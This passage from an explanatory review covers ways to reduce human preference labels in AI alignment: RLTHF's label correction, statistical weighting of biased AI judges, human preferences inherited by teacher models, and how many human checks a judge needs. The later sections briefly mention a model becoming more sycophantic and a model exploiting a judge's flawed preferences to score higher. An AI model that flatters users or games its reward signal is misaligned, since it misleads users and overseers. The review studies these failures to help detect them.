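RLTHF beat the full set of human labels on both datasets, but its human labels were unusually good. Xu and colleagues took them from the published labels, after training a reward model on all of those labels and reversing the ones that conflicted with its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The 6% of labels that RLTHF used therefore contained information from the other 94%. A developer starting without human labels couldn't make this correction and would probably need more than 6% or 7%. Xu and colleagues suggest that annotators with less work would make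 fewer mistakes, but they did not test this.

The published human labels also scored only 1.8 points higher than GPT-4o's on HH-RLHF and 0.2 points higher on TL;DR, so replacing them all with GPT-4o's would have lost very little. Correcting labels produced larger gains.

How the method uses human labels matters as much as how many it has. In a version that started with GPT-4o mini's labels for HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. It reached only 75.7% without any human labels, and 75.8% with human labels but without repeating them or discarding doubtful AI labels. This may explain why simpler mixtures of human and AI labels have helped little. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones for summaries, and Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures rarely did better than the better of the two sources alone. Neither study directed human labeling to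 the pairs that were difficult for the model.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats combining a few human labels with many biased AI labels as a statistical problem. An example shows why it matters how often the AI judge agrees with people. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two replies. The judge labels a huge number of pairs and prefers the longer reply 70% of the time. People label 400 of the same pairs and prefer it 60% of the time, so the developer subtracts 10 points from the judge's figure. If the judge and the people disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the corrected figure has a standard error of 2.4 points, which is no better than using the 400 human labels alone.

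If the judge instead prefers the longer reply 64% of the time and disagrees with people on only a tenth of the pairs, the standard error is 1.6 points. Matching that without the judge would take almost 1,000 human labels. Weighting the two sources more carefully would help modestly even in the first case. Training a model is more complicated than estimating one percentage, but a judge with 75% agreement may replace fewer human labels than one would expect from its low price.

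### Human preferences inside the teacher

The main objection to many of these savings is that the models writing or judging the answers themselves learned from human preferences. For example, GPT-4o's labels in RLTHF depend on feedback OpenAI had already collected. The table groups methods by the source of their training signal.

| Source of the pairs, labels or text | Methods | Human judgments behind them |
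|---|---|---|
| Base model | RLCD, AlignEZ, PT-ALIGN | Instructions and rules |
| Public votes or an automatic scorer | Preference model pretraining, conditional training | Votes, reverted edits and rated comments |
| Instruction-tuned model without reinforcement learning | RLAIF as tested by Lee and colleagues | Examples of good answers |
| Fully post-trained assistant | Delta learning, CLAIR, safety pretraining, RLTHF | Preferences collected for earlier models |

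A developer who can already use such an assistant does save on human preference data, because someone else has paid for the labels and reusing them costs almost nothing. But the methods in the last row pass on preferences from an earlier model, so they can't show that alignment is possible before anyone has collected human preferences. They may also pass on the earlier model's faults, as when delta learning made Olmo 3 more sycophantic.

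The methods in the first row give the fairest evidence on front-loading. They show that a base model can produce a useful contrast from written instructions, but they were tested on fairly small models from 2023 to 2025. Repeating the experiments with a newer base model would be an imperfect test, because its pretraining data probably include conversations with assistants trained on human feedback.

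Human comparisons may not be the most important part of a teacher model's training. The PaLM 2 labelers were instruction-tuned but had not gone through reinforcement learning, and their labels worked about as well as human ones. In the RLCD experiments, base LLaMA models judging harmlessness agreed less than half the time with a reward model trained on human preferences. This suggests that much of the ability to judge comes from instruction tuning, though the experiments used different models and tasks. A better test would be to have the base, SFT and final assistant versions of one model label the same pairs, then train a separate model on each set of labels.

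### What people still have to judge

Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the earliest use of RLAIF. Its reward model learned harmlessness from AI labels and helpfulness from human labels, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025). Lambert notes that AI feedback can also replace human feedback entirely.

Using a model instead of people to judge harmlessness makes sense for replies that almost everyone would consider harmful, but less sense where people disagree about what counts as harm, because the model's label hides the disagreement. In Banerjee and colleagues' check on summaries, the judge model's labels matched one author's more often than the other's. If that difference is real, training on the model's labels would favour one person's taste without anyone choosing to. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained experts remain the standard in medicine, law and employment,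 where a model's biases could do serious harm.

People also need to check the judge, which takes far fewer labels than training does. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of an agreement rate near 75% is about 1.4 percentage points, and the labels would cost about $1,300 at Banerjee and colleagues' price. Lambert explains that developers now use model judges for evaluation as well as training, which makes this check especially important. If the same judge does both, a model that learns a fault in the judge's preferences can score higher because of it.

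New kinds of failure are harder to find when people check only doubtful labels. If a judge consistently prefers flattering replies, the reward model will learn this preference and agree with the judge's labels, so RLTHF will not send those pairs to people. Xu and colleagues do ask users to check a sample of well-supported labels at the start, but it contains less than 0.1% of the data and could easily miss a fault that affects a few percent of replies. Developers should also have people read a larger random sample, including pairs on which the judge and the reward model agree.
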